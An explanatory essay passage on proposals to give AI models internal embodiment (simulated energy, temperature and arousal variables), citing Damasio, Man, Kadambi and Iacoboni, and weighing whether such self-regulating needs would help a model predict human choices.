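Some researchers want to go further and build machines that have to keep themselves in working order. In 2019, Antonio Damasio, who proposed the somatic marker hypothesis, and Kingson Man argued for making such robots out of soft materials. They thought these robots might develop something like feelings and come to care about what they do. Like the enactivists, they connected caring with having to stay alive, but they thought a machine might meet a version of that condition.

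Damasio also worked with Kadambi and colleagues on a proposal that models need internal as well as external embodiment. They suggest adding variables for energy, heat stress and arousal, which would change over time and affect how rewarding different outcomes are. In one test, a model would have to keep its simulated energy and temperature stable by resting or looking for food, even when this interfered with its assigned task. Another would link the internal states of several agents to see whether they helped one another. Kadambi and colleagues cite experiments in which simple artificial agents helped others only when researchers had linked their states in this way.

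According to UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body'*, the variables could track a system's uncertainty, processing load or confidence, and would not have to copy human biology. Marco Iacoboni, one of the senior researchers, argues that a system without internal penalties has no intrinsic reason to avoid overconfident mistakes or resist manipulation. His argument concerns how AI systems should behave, and it could be right even if internal embodiment did not improve forecasts of human choices.

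Such variables seem unlikely to help with most forecasts. A model's energy level describes only the model. To predict whether the woman with the chocolate will break her diet at six, engineers would have to set the model's hunger to match hers, using a report or a measurement, and make it rise after a meal at the same rate as hers. But an ordinary program could use the same measurement and rate without having any needs of its own.

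Simulated needs would be most useful for predicting behaviour in situations that nobody has recorded. An agent that has to find food and rest might learn on its own to eat before a long journey, as the rats learned to warm up before an injection of alcohol. If people with similar needs did the same, the simulation could predict their behaviour without data on that situation. This would be success in the structural sense, but it would depend on giving the agent realistic needs and surroundings.

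To test whether self-regulation helps a model predict human choices, researchers could compare two versions of the model. One would have to maintain its own energy, while the other would receive the same energy readings as text. Both would predict what people choose after an unusually late lunch. The version with its own needs might do worse, because it could project its own current state onto other people.
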